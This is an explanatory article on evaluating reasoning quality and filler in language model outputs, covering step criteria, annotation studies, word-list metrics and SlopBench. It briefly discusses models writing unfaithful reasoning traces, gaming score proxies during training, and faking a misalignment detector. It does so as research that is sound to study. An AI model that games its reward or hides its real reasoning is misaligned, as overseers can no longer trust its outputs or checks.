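# Measuring reasoning quality and filler in language model outputs without contaminating training

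## Sound reasoning, filler, and how a score gets into training

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most published comparisons of these models are based on how often the final answer is right. They leave out reasoning quality and filler, which readers also care about. Reasoning quality is how well the steps of an argument are grounded, follow from one another and help reach the conclusion, whether or not the answer is right. Filler is text that adds length but nothing the reader needs.

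A measure is any procedure that turns an output into a score for reasoning quality or filler. Evaluators count words and phrases, check steps against a known solution, ask people to mark texts, or prompt a second language model (a model judge) to grade them, often with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Most of these measures are proxies, meaning that they stand in for the quality people care about and don't always match it. Developers also use scores to train and choose models, which causes much of the trouble because training towards a score can raise it without improving the writing.

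### How a model learns to answer

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but poor at answering questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B is asked to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

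That further training, known as post-training, usually starts with imitation. Developers show the model examples of questions with good answers, and it learns to predict those answers token by token. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. People can supply the reward by comparing answers, but they are too slow to compare millions. Developers therefore collect a limited set of human comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer. Its score then serves as the reward. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can supply the reward by comparing the answer with a known one or running the code.

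Imitation learning gives every token a target, while reinforcement learning usually assigns one reward to the whole response. When a long answer scores well, reinforcement learning therefore tends to make both the argument and the polite sign-off more likely, along with everything else in the response.

Models with a lot of this training tend to write at length before they answer. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides the exchange into a query (everything the model receives), a reasoning trace (the intermediate text, also called the chain of thought), and an answer. The answer can also contain argument, and it is often the only part a user reads. Bad reasoning and filler can appear in either the trace or the answer.

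### Four criteria for a reasoning step

Researchers in this field have used the same words for different things. Lee and Hockenmaier's survey sorts their criteria into four.

Groundedness is whether a step is true to the query. If a document in the query gives the drummer Buddy Rich's birthplace as New York, a step that gives it as Chicago is ungrounded.

A step is valid if it is free of error. For questions of fact and common sense, researchers usually check whether earlier steps entail it, or at least do not contradict it. In mathematics, they check whether the calculation is right. The same false step can be ungrounded or invalid, depending on what it conflicts with. Suppose a step gives 1965 as the year Albert Einstein died. The step is ungrounded if the query gives the year as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76, because those add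 up to 1955.

A step is coherent if the earlier steps supply what it presupposes. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if no earlier line explains where the 42 came from. Deleting a middle step from a sound proof makes the next step incoherent but leaves it valid, because it still follows from the steps before the gap. How large a gap is acceptable depends on the reader. Lee and Hockenmaier cite one research team that counted "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step and another that did not.

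A step has utility if it helps to reach the correct answer. In the Game of 24, for example, a player has to make 24 from four numbers. With 4, 5, 6 and 7, starting with 5 + 7 = 12 is useful because the player can then finish with 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. When nobody has written out a solution, researchers can estimate a step's utility as the chance of reaching the correct answer from that step. This takes little effort because it needs only the correct answer, but it can give credit to a false step that happens to lead to that answer.

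Utility also connects reasoning quality to filler, because a redundant step may be grounded, valid and coherent without advancing the argument.

The four criteria work best on short, orderly traces. Traces from many current models include hesitation, exploration and backtracking. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that when a model makes a wrong step and then corrects it, the wrong step will score badly on validity and utility, although catching the mistake was good reasoning.

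### Correct answers and faithful traces

A model can write an invalid trace and still get the answer right, for instance by guessing it from the query. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, therefore want evaluators to score the trace separately from the answer. They call a trace valid when each step is correct under the rules of its domain and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. They want evaluators to check this mechanically where possible, such as by redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker. Otherwise, they accept rubric grading by a model or person as weaker evidence.

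Faithfulness is a separate property: whether the trace reflects what actually produced the answer. (Some researchers use the word for agreement with a source text, which is closer to groundedness.) *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a faithful trace as one where information passes from the prompt into the trace and from the trace into the answer. When a trace is unfaithful, information goes from the prompt to the answer without passing through the trace, which can look plausible even though it isn't the computation that produced the answer. Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing for faithfulness by changing a step that ought to affect the result and seeing whether the answer changes.

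A reasoning trace can be valid but unfaithful, as when a model recalls an answer from its training data and writes a flawless derivation beside it. If a model relies on a miscalculation and reports it, the trace is faithful but invalid. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) likewise treats the standards for good reasoning and the faithfulness of a trace as separate questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) mentions that models can keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, which is relevant to filler as well as faithfulness.

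A competent reader can check validity by reading the trace, but checking faithfulness usually takes experiments on the model. Nwadike and colleagues think traces can still be useful evidence when they are imperfectly faithful, and recommend that researchers measure and report faithfulness instead of assuming it.

### Filler, length and slop

Filler is harder to measure than length because it depends on what the reader needs. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, start from a "minimal sufficient answer", the shortest response that raters still judge correct, clear and sufficient. Text beyond it might restate the prompt, add a generic caveat or open with a compliment. They argue that without such a baseline, a length score mixes padding with content the answer needs. They picked questions with short, settled answers, such as what the capital of Australia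 is. The minimal sufficient answer is much less clear for a request to explain the causes of the First World War.

Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, sort the contents of a response into six kinds:

- the minimal answer itself
- additional helpful information ("Paris. *It is a center of art and culture*")
- explanation of how the model got there
- conversational touches, such as "I hope that helps!"
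- redundant text, such as a closing summary of what the response has just covered
- irrelevant text

The last three are filler for almost any reader. Helpful additions and explanations are harder to judge. The remark about art and culture is padding to someone filling in a form, but someone planning a trip might welcome it. The same is true of the dates of Bush's terms in Tülu 3's reply. Poddar and colleagues want models to give minimal answers by default, but their aim is to save the energy each extra token uses, which calls for shorter answers than serving the reader does.

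A long text, such as a twenty-page proof, can have no filler, and even a phrase as short as "Great question!" is filler. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "density" for the amount of substantive content relative to length.

Slop is a broader and more pejorative term than filler, used for low-quality text that seems machine-made. MINT Research's *AI Slop*, a review of definitions, traces the word's spread to a widely shared post by deepfates, a poet and technologist. The programmer Simon Willison adopted the word in May 2024, comparing slop to spam and emphasizing that readers hadn't asked for it. Merriam-Webster defines it by low quality, quantity and production by AI. Kommers and colleagues, whom the review also covers, list typical features rather than give a strict definition: superficial competence, little effort and mass production.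 Shaib and colleagues include factual errors, bias and tone in their taxonomy, as well as density. They also note that text by people can read as slop, and that plenty of AI text does not. A slop score can't also serve as a filler score, because a terse false sentence may be slop without containing any filler, and an answer that few people would call slop may still contain filler such as a courteous sign-off.

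### One question, four answers

Suppose someone asks, "Was 1900 a leap year?" A sound, concise answer is "No. A year that ends in 00 is a leap year only if 400 divides it, and 400 does not divide 1900." An unsound answer with the same structure is "No. A year is a leap year only if 4 divides it, and 4 does not divide 1900." The second answer reaches the right conclusion, but 4 does divide 1900 (4 × 475 = 1900).

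A padded version of either answer would begin, "Great question! Leap years can be surprisingly tricky, so let's look at this one carefully. You want to know whether 1900 was a leap year." It would end, "So, to sum up, 1900 was not a leap year. I hope that helps!"

The table scores all four with simple measures. The phrase count covers the stock expressions "great question", "to sum up" and "I hope that helps".

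| Answer | Final answer | Words | Stock phrases | False steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, tight | right | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound, padded | right | 61 | 3 | 0 |
| Unsound, tight | right | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Unsound, padded | right | 57 | 3 | 1 |

An evaluator who marks only the final answer gives all four full credit. One who rewards brevity ranks the unsound tight answer first, because the true rule takes four more words to state. Scoring on both the final answer and brevity still ranks it first. A judge who mistakes length for thoroughness prefers both padded answers, even the one with the false step, to the sound, tight one. Counting stock phrases separates padded answers from tight ones but misses the false step, while checking the steps catches it but misses the padding. An evaluator who first rejects the answers with a false step, then picks the remaining one with fewer stock phrases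 or fewer words, selects the sound, tight answer.

Even word count would be misleading for a fifth answer that was 60 words long because it explained why the calendar drops three leap days every 400 years. If the reader had asked why, none of that explanation would be filler.

### How a measure loses its value

Suppose a developer rewards a model for a low count of listed filler phrases. "Great question!" will become rarer, but the model can lower the count without reducing padding by opening with "What an interesting thing to ask!", which is not on the list.

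The economist Charles Goodhart described the general pattern in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy: a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in the wording that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

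Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. Here the model scores higher on new examples too, but the score is an imperfect measure of what people want. Typically quality rises with the score for a while, then falls as the score keeps climbing. When quality starts to fall depends on the score's flaws and on the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training or selection pushes outputs towards a higher score.

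Contamination is the loss of a measure's value as evidence, and it can happen by three routes.

**Leaked test items.** Benchmarks sit on public web pages that developers scrape for training data, and users paste test questions into chatbots whose logs may later become training data. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two degrees of the problem. If the training data contain the test items themselves, the test may measure only memory. If they contain thousands of problems of the same type, a model may solve a new one by following a familiar pattern, with little reasoning. Developers look for leaks by searching for overlapping strings of words, which is how the Tülu 3 team found items from the mathematics benchmark MATH in a popular open training set. Such a search can miss a copy with the numbers changed. Model solutions and rubrics for measuring reasoning and filler can leak as well as questions.

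A developer may use the output of a model judge, a phrase counter or a step checker directly as a training reward. The score then affects training even if no test items leak. Training pushes the model towards whatever earns a high score, including outputs that exploit flaws in the scoring.

A developer may keep the measure out of training and still use it to choose among finished models or training recipes. This usually puts weaker pressure on the measure than training on it does, and the Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses a small calculation to argue that the pressure also differs in kind. In its example, one training idea in ten yields an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as it should, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned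 ones. A team that tries ideas at random and keeps the first model to pass therefore has an even chance of getting an aligned one. If the team instead trains a model to pass, and passing is easy to fake, the post puts the chance at about 10%, the same as with no test. The same calculation applies if the test is for sound reasoning instead of alignment.

Instead of picking at random, real teams use earlier scores to decide what to try next and aim for the highest score, so they can overfit to a test they never trained on. The post concedes this but argues that the problem is much milder in practice. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects any general rule and argues that some proxies are more useful in training and others are more useful held out of it.

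A held-out measure is used only to check the result of training, so its items and scores stay out of training itself. If a team uses such a measure to pick the best of fifty training runs, it becomes a less reliable check, since the winning score is partly luck. According to Lambert, the leading laboratories focus on raising their scores on a few chosen evaluations and keep others as independent tests, but none discloses which are which. Outsiders can sometimes find leaked items by searching public training data, but they have no comparable way to find out whether a developer used a score as a reward or to choose a model.

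## What readers mark as filler: annotation and reading studies

The most direct way to find filler is to ask readers to mark it. Shaib and colleagues did this with professional copy-editors, after asking a group of experts what they meant by slop.

### Seven codes from nineteen experts

The 19 experts worked in language technology, machine learning, writing, linguistics, engineering and philosophy. Eleven had already come across the word "slop" in connection with AI, and 14 used language models more than twice a week. Each expert defined slop and listed the features that make a text slop. The researchers sorted the answers into seven codes under three themes. The last column of the table shows how many experts mentioned each feature.

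| Theme | Code | What it covers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | many words, little content | 5 |
| | Relevance | content that doesn't serve the question or purpose | 9 |
| Information quality | Factuality | false or invented claims | 7 |
| | Bias | one-sided claims, or no point of view where the text needs one | 2 |
| Style quality | Structure | repetition; formulaic patterns | 7; 2 |
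| | Coherence | poor organization, hard to follow | 6 |
| | Tone | verbosity; unnatural phrasing; wrong register; needlessly complex words | 5; 4; 3; 1 |

This scheme covers filler under its codes for density, relevance, repetition and verbosity, so a filler score based on it would have to use those codes and ignore the overall verdict.

Five copy-editors tried the codes on ten news articles and ten short answers, then met to settle how to apply them. They disagreed mostly about terms and how much to mark. Three of them, each with 15 to 30 years' experience, went on to the main study. The news articles averaged 871 words. Journalists wrote some, and Claude, GPT-4o or o1-pro wrote others, sometimes with instructions to avoid the obvious signs of machine writing. The short answers averaged 55 words, and several models wrote them in reply to real search queries. Each editor read 71 articles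 and 41 answers, including 45 articles and 10 answers that all three read. For each text, the editor first said whether it was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages and assigned one or more codes to each.

The editors largely highlighted the same passages. Regardless of the code they chose, the overlap for the three pairs of editors was 0.80, 0.64 and 0.67, where 1 is complete overlap. Texts that both editors left unmarked also score 1, which can raise the average. The editors agreed little more than chance would predict on whether a whole text was slop. On average, they called 36% of texts slop. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was −0.12, 0.11 and 0.01 for the three pairs. Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, was 0.07, 0.21 and 0.16.

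### How kappa and AC1 differ

Suppose two readers each label the same 200 texts, and each calls 70 of them (35%) slop.

| | Reader B: slop | Reader B: not slop |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: slop | 27 | 43 |
| Reader A: not slop | 43 | 87 |

They agree on 27 + 87 = 114 texts, or 57%. Some of that agreement would happen even if they labelled at random, so both statistics subtract an estimate of chance agreement. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the estimate, each statistic is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

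For kappa, *e* is how often the two would agree if each kept their own labelling rate but chose the texts at random. They would both say "slop" on 0.35 × 0.35 of the texts and both say "not slop" on 0.65 × 0.65, which adds up to 0.545. Kappa is therefore 0.025 / 0.455, or about 0.05.

For AC1 with two labels, *e* is 2 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.455, so AC1 is 0.115 / 0.545, or about 0.21. This estimate of chance agreement is never above 0.5, and it shrinks as one label becomes rare. Kappa's estimate rises instead, because when nearly every text gets the same label, random labelling at the same rates would produce nearly complete agreement. Readers then have little room to improve on chance, so two raters can agree on almost everything and still get a low kappa. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) call this a paradox in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*.

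Kappa and AC1, two measures of agreement, can differ widely on the same judgments. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examined "rather than" in papers on natural language processing (NLP), where the phrase often introduces a statement of what the work does not do. Two experienced reviewers, both among the paper's authors, marked 1,000 uses as legitimate or annoying without knowing which papers they came from. Of the 989 uses left after unreadable items were dropped, one reviewer found 91 annoying and the other found 66. Kappa was 0.18 and AC1 was 0.86. AC1 was high because neither reviewer minded 851 of the uses. Both reviewers objected to only 19 of the 138 uses that at least one found annoying, and this overlap is more informative than either coefficient about whether readers pick out the same bad passages.

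The low prevalence of slop, to which Shaib and colleagues attribute their low kappas, explains little here, because 36% is not rare. In the worked example, which has about the same rate and the same AC1 as their best pair, the readers agree on 57% of texts, and random labelling would produce agreement on 54.5%. Shaib and colleagues also describe their AC1 values as "poor to fair", terms from a scale for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying that scale to AC1, since the same labels usually give a higher AC1 than kappa.

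Editors agreed more on individual codes than on the overall verdict, at least on AC1: 0.75 for factuality, 0.73 for bias, 0.55 for density, 0.51 for coherence, 0.24 for both relevance and tone, and 0.15 for structure. No kappa was above 0.18. These AC1 scores are averages, and one editor differed from the other two on density, the code closest to filler. Those two had an AC1 of 0.94 with each other but only 0.23 and 0.30 with the third, who marked about 13 passages per news article while they marked about six and four. Counts of marked passages are therefore comparable only between texts read by the same editor.

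### What goes with a verdict of slop

Texts with more marked passages were more likely to get the verdict "slop". The correlation was 0.70 for news and 0.51 for the short answers. Part of this comes from the procedure, because the same person gave the verdict and then marked the passages, and the written guide told editors to highlight passages if they had answered yes. (They could also mark passages in a text they had passed.)

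To see which faults mattered most, Shaib and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each code raises the odds of a slop verdict. Over all the texts, every one of the seven codes raised them, with relevance (a coefficient of 0.06), density and tone (0.05 each) the strongest. The two kinds of text differed:

- In news articles, coherence, tone, density, relevance and bias predicted the verdict.
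- In short answers, factuality and structure were the strongest predictors.

A 55-word answer has little room for padding, and someone who types a question into a search engine mostly wants the right answer, while a news reader has to read an 871-word article. A filler score tuned on articles may therefore be a poor measure of filler in short answers.

The editors also differed from one another. When the researchers ran the regression on the news articles separately for each editor, density was the only significant predictor for one editor, while density, relevance, factuality and bias were all significant for another. No code was significant for the third, who marked the most. Low density came closest to a shared standard, though it was significant for only two of the three editors.

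### Automatic metrics and model judges against the editors

Shaib and colleagues then tried to predict the verdicts automatically. They gave simple statistical classifiers several sets of features, including word statistics, existing text metrics such as repetition and readability, and syntax, such as the depth of the sentence structure and the length of noun phrases. The classifiers did best with syntax alone, with one reaching an AUROC of 0.64 (±0.06) and another 0.68 (±0.09). AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen slop text than to a randomly chosen text that isn't slop, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers knew of no reliable automatic metric for relevance, factuality or coherence.

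They also gave three language models the guide the editors had used and asked for a verdict on each text.

| | Texts called slop | Share of its slop verdicts that people shared | Share of people's slop texts it found | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 38% | 12% | 0.01 |
| o3-mini | 7% | 42% | 8% | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 25% | 8% | −0.01 |
| People | about 35% | | | |

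When GPT-5 called a text slop, it was right 38% of the time, barely better than the roughly 35% expected from picking texts at random. The models' kappas with the editors are low, but they are in the same range as the editors' kappas with each other. No judge can agree closely with readers who don't agree among themselves, and the same limit applies to the AUROC figures. The models failed more clearly by missing most of what people marked as slop.

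Finding the faulty passages is a fairer test, since the editors overlapped much more there, but GPT-5 still did badly. According to the paper's table, the editors had marked 14% of the characters GPT-5 highlighted, and it found 11% of what they had marked. (The paper's text gives 8% and 12%.) Showing it up to five worked examples made little difference. Qwen-7B, a much smaller model, reached 32% and 30% after training on human marks. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about one code at a time, it marked 374 passages, compared with 135 marked by people, and still missed nearly all the text people had highlighted.

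### Text that is hard to read without being padded

An editor who cuts padding makes a text shorter, but a shorter text isn't always easier to read. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for the opposite fault, language packed too tightly. They didn't test readers. They counted features that earlier laboratory work had linked to slow or difficult reading:

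- a verb that normally needs a living subject, used with a thing ("The whole conversation is eating its own tail")
- a noun turned into a verb ("calendar it")
- three or more nouns in a stack ("horror movie soundtrack generator")
- a relative clause without "that" ("the job you hate")
- a long distance between words that belong together grammatically
- rare word sequences, including pairs of words that never occur in a large reference collection

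Their first experiment covered 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier when the researchers collected the text in September 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The other five were small open models. Twelve models each held ten conversations with another model playing the user (120 in total). The nine leading models each worked through five programming projects (45 sessions), and all 14 models wrote 70 essays each (980 essays). For comparison, the researchers used film subtitles, posts from the question site StackExchange, and 2,934 highly graded essays by American school students on the same seven topics as the models' essays.

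All nine leading models used rare word sequences more often than people did, and more often made inanimate things the subjects of verbs meant for living beings. Both comparisons come from the essays, because the researchers had no separate human baseline for these features in chat and coding. In conversation, most of the nine also had longer distances between grammatically related words, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that".

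People and models may write about different things, so Clark and colleagues added a second comparison. They machine-translated every sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps roughly the same meaning but changes the wording. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, a plainer way to say the same thing was available. Most of the features did become rarer, more so in chat and coding than in essays. Machine translation tends to flatten unusual wording in any text, so a drop alone is weaker evidence than the difference between models. Text from the Llama models and the untuned version of Olmo, an open model, changed little, while text from the Olmo version trained for reasoning changed as much as text from the frontier models. The trend can also reverse, as Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons, although only eight of the differences exceeded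 the margin of error.

The second experiment tested a possible cause. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn a structured description of an event into an English sentence. A correct sentence earned 1 point, minus a penalty for each token. Every sentence had two acceptable wordings. In three of the four constructions used in training, one wording was a token shorter, as in "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". The researchers tried four penalties (0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 per token), with and without a second term that kept the model close to its original behaviour, and ran each combination three times, for 24 runs.

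Without the second term, even the smallest penalty made the model drop "that" over 98% of the time in the constructions it had trained on. People vary, and tend to keep "that" when the next words are hard to predict. With no penalty, the model's preference ranged from 0% to 100% between runs. With the second term, the shift was more gradual because, in the researchers' formula for the ideal outcome, the odds of the shorter wording are multiplied by e^(λΔ/β), where λ is the penalty, Δ the number of tokens saved and β the strength of the second term. At their setting of β = 0.04, saving one token multiplies the odds by about 1.3 under the smallest penalty and about 12 under the largest.

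The habit spread to similar constructions that were absent from training, such as "sure (that) the door was locked". It spread less to unrelated ones: of the four, only the possessive changed ("the old house's roof" for "the roof of the old house"), and only without the second term. This is a proof of concept in a very small model, and Clark and colleagues can only speculate that similar pressure explains the style of frontier models. The result is still a warning for anyone who plans to reward brevity, because a length penalty rewards removing "I hope that helps!" as much as removing words that make a sentence easier to follow.

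For *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 496 human articles with the same content, then estimated reading times with a program trained on recordings of people's eye movements. The rewrites were shorter and slightly quicker to read in total, but they used longer and rarer words and were slower to read per word. Nobody read the articles for the study, so the reading times are predictions about an average reader.

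### When individual readers disagree with the average

Developers usually pool many people's judgements. For example, the public site Chatbot Arena shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question, asks which is better, and combines the votes into one ranking of models. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) examined how well that ranking fits individual voters. For each of the 115 people in an Arena dataset who had cast at least 25 votes, they computed a separate ranking of up to 20 models and measured its correlation with the overall ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

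With the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model the strength that best explains all the votes together, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of voters had correlations below 0.1. With Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts the two models' ratings slightly after each vote, the average was 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is "actively misleading" for many people.

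That conclusion is too strong for these data. The voters asked 59 questions on average, so each of 20 models would appear about six times in one person's votes, and fewer than three times for someone with the minimum of 25. A ranking from so few votes is mostly luck, and it would correlate poorly with the overall ranking even if everyone had the same taste. The gap between 0.04 and 0.43 on identical votes also suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the calculation. Splitting each voter's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would be one way to check, but the study has no such test. The researchers report that predicting a voter's ranking from their topics and writing style gives an error 12% to 35% lower than a guess based on the average. However, they chose their prediction model by its score on the same 18 voters they used to measure this improvement, so some of it is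 probably luck too. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) also found their crowd votes too noisy to confirm or contradict their ranking of models by slop.

Averaging more votes reduces the effect of noise, but it doesn't resolve disagreements about taste. If half of readers want an explanation after the answer and half consider it padding, a million votes will produce a precise average of 50% that doesn't match any reader's preference. A reward model trained on the pooled votes would then have no consistent preference to learn, or would learn the preference of whichever group voted more often.

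In the "rather than" study, Zamaraeva and colleagues separated inconsistency from differences in taste by putting 40 earlier items per batch back into each reviewer's queue under new identifiers. The two reviewers repeated their own labels 76% and 84% of the time, and agreed with each other 74% of the time. On the annoying uses, each reviewer agreed with their own earlier labels far more often than with the other reviewer's. At least part of their disagreement was therefore a difference in taste, which more votes would not remove.

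### What reader studies can and cannot establish

Readers who disagree about single passages can still give reliable answers about groups of texts. The two reviewers found 1.6% and 0% of the uses of "rather than" annoying in papers from 2019, compared with 11.5% and 8.3% in papers from 2026. The phrase had also become about seven times as common. If each use has the same independent chance *p* of annoying a reader, the probability that a paper with *k* uses annoys that reader at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A typical 2026 paper has six uses, which gives a probability of 52% for the stricter reviewer. The reviewers expected to dislike the newer papers, but they didn't know which passages came from them, so this expectation can't easily explain the difference.

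The percentages are less stable. In a later session with other uses from 2026 papers, the stricter reviewer's rate rose from 11.5% to 17.9%, while the other's fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. A developer who has one set of outputs marked in March and another in June can't tell whether the model or the readers changed. Mixing old and new outputs in one blind session avoids this problem.

Readers' approval is also weak evidence of sound reasoning. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, showed 20 NLP experts pairs of passages from research papers, one as the researchers had written it and one that GPT-3.5 had polished. Overall, the experts rated the polished versions more understandable and more exciting, even though they expressed negative attitudes towards language models. In contrast to the studies of slop, this result suggests that a model can improve a draft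 for expert readers. But a passage can be clear and pleasant to read and still be wrong. A copy-editor who didn't know the real leap-year rule would probably find nothing to mark in the short answer that states a false one.

None of these studies directly tested whether the marked text was filler. Researchers could test this by deleting the passages one group of readers marked, giving the shortened text to a second group with a task to complete, and checking whether that group did worse than people who had the original. Without such a test, the marks are evidence of what particular readers would cut, and other readers might need some of it.

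## Counting filler in the text: word lists, repetition and length

Human readers are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. A program that counts words or phrases is fast and always gives the same text the same score. But it only detects surface features, such as a stock phrase or a repeated opening, and someone has to decide beforehand which features indicate filler.

### Word lists and the Slop-Score

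The usual way to build a word list is to compare machine text with human text. In *Antislop* (2025), Paech, Roush and colleagues had several models each write 2,000 pieces from Reddit creative-writing prompts. They divided the frequency of each word and short phrase by its frequency in human writing, and listed those with the highest ratios. In text from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common as in human text. The phrase "heart hammered ribs", counted after common words such as "against" were removed, was 1,192 times as common.

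An expression can have a high ratio and still be rare. If people use a name once in 100 million words and a model uses it once in 100,000, the ratio is 1,000, but the name will appear in only about one of every hundred 1,000-word stories. Model families also overuse different expressions, so a list built from one family's output can miss another's.

The EQ-Bench Slop-Score, which Paech created, turns such lists into a single number. Materzok (2026), in *Output-Space Search*, gives its three components and their weights:

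- listed words (60%)
- constructions of the form "not X, but Y" (25%)
- listed three-word phrases (15%)

If the components scored 40, 80 and 20 on a common scale, the total would be 0.60 × 40 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.15 × 20 = 47. A higher score means more formulaic text.

Materzok trained a small model to write stories with varying amounts of the default style of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Across about 7,000 stories, the Slop-Score had a correlation of 0.57 with the amount of that style requested. This is some evidence that the score detects formulaic writing, and Materzok used it only for that purpose, "not as a general text-quality metric". One sample story has a fairly low score of 34, compared with 82 for the most formulaic sample. It is about a grandmother's plum sauce, but the only fruit the narrator prepares in the printed excerpt is apples. A word list can't catch that inconsistency, and it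 can penalise words the text needs, such as "tapestry" in an essay about weaving.

Repetition can be measured without a word list. Compression software shrinks a file by storing repeated strings more briefly, so Shaib and colleagues measure repetition by how much a text shrinks. A text shrinks more if its closing summary reuses earlier sentences, but paraphrasing them may have little effect.

### Two measures of density

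Shaib and colleagues also suggest two measures of density. One is token entropy, which measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token. If the model gives the possible next tokens probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, in bits. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits.

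Shaib and colleagues calculate a text's mean entropy with GPT-2, a small, old model, and interpret a high mean as a sign of low density. That interpretation is doubtful, because in information theory a less predictable token carries more information. The last few words of "I hope this email finds you well" are easy to predict, so their entropy is low, and a text full of such phrases would count as dense by this measure.

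Propositional idea density estimates how many ideas a text expresses per word. *Talk2Me* uses a simple version, which divides the number of verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions by the total number of words. "The old gray mare has a very large nose" has five such words (old, gray, has, very, large) out of nine, so its density is 5/9, or 0.56. *Idea density for predicting Alzheimer's disease from transcribed speech* (Sirts, Piguet and Johnson, 2017) scores the same sentence 6/9 because it counts "has" twice, once for the mare and once for the nose.

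Neither calculation uses the reader's question, so neither can detect irrelevance. Ten of the 22 words in the first section's sound answer to "Was 1900 a leap year?" count as ideas, so its density is 0.45. The sentence about the mare has a higher density, even though it doesn't answer that question.

Idea density can also miss speech that is fluent but empty. People with Alzheimer's disease often repeat ideas and speak vaguely, yet when Sirts and colleagues analysed descriptions of a picture, the standard program for idea density gave patients a higher average (0.518) than healthy speakers (0.491). After studying the transcripts, they wrote a version that leaves out repeated ideas, vague sentences and some other material. It gave patients a lower average (0.168) than healthy speakers (0.194).

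A related measure, semantic idea density, counts mentions of things that a description of the picture should include. Patients also scored lower on an automated approximation, at 0.380 compared with 0.427. This kind of count can detect irrelevance, but it needs a new list of expected items for every question.

High idea density isn't always good for the reader either. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) includes it among measures that researchers have tied to reading effort, so a very high score may indicate the overpacked language that Clark and colleagues studied.

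### How SlopBench scores a model

SlopBench (Roongta and colleagues, September 2026) combines four counts to compare models. The researchers work at Slashy, which makes an AI-assisted email program and chooses other companies' models for it, so the ranking bears on their employer's business. They wrote 112 tasks: 30 emails, 27 essays, 27 workplace chat messages and 28 social media posts. They labelled 38 of these "held out" but published them with the rest. Eighteen models answered each task up to ten times, producing 19,928 outputs. The benchmark measures only what the researchers call surface slop, not truth or reasoning.

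Each axis runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score is worse. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 100 become 100.

| Axis | Weight | Formula | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.35 | 100 × mean of max(0, *n*/*u* − 1) | *n*: words in the answer; *u*: the task's upper limit |
| Repeated openings | 0.30 | 100 × (*p* − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*) | *N*: answers per task; *p*: share that begin with the most common five words, averaged over tasks |
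| Paragraph rhythm | 0.20 | 100 × (1 − *v*/*h*) | *v*, *h*: average spread (standard deviation) of paragraph lengths in the model's texts and in human texts |
| Stock expressions | 0.15 | 100 × (*r* − 1) / 2, averaged over the list | *r*: the model's rate of use divided by the human rate |

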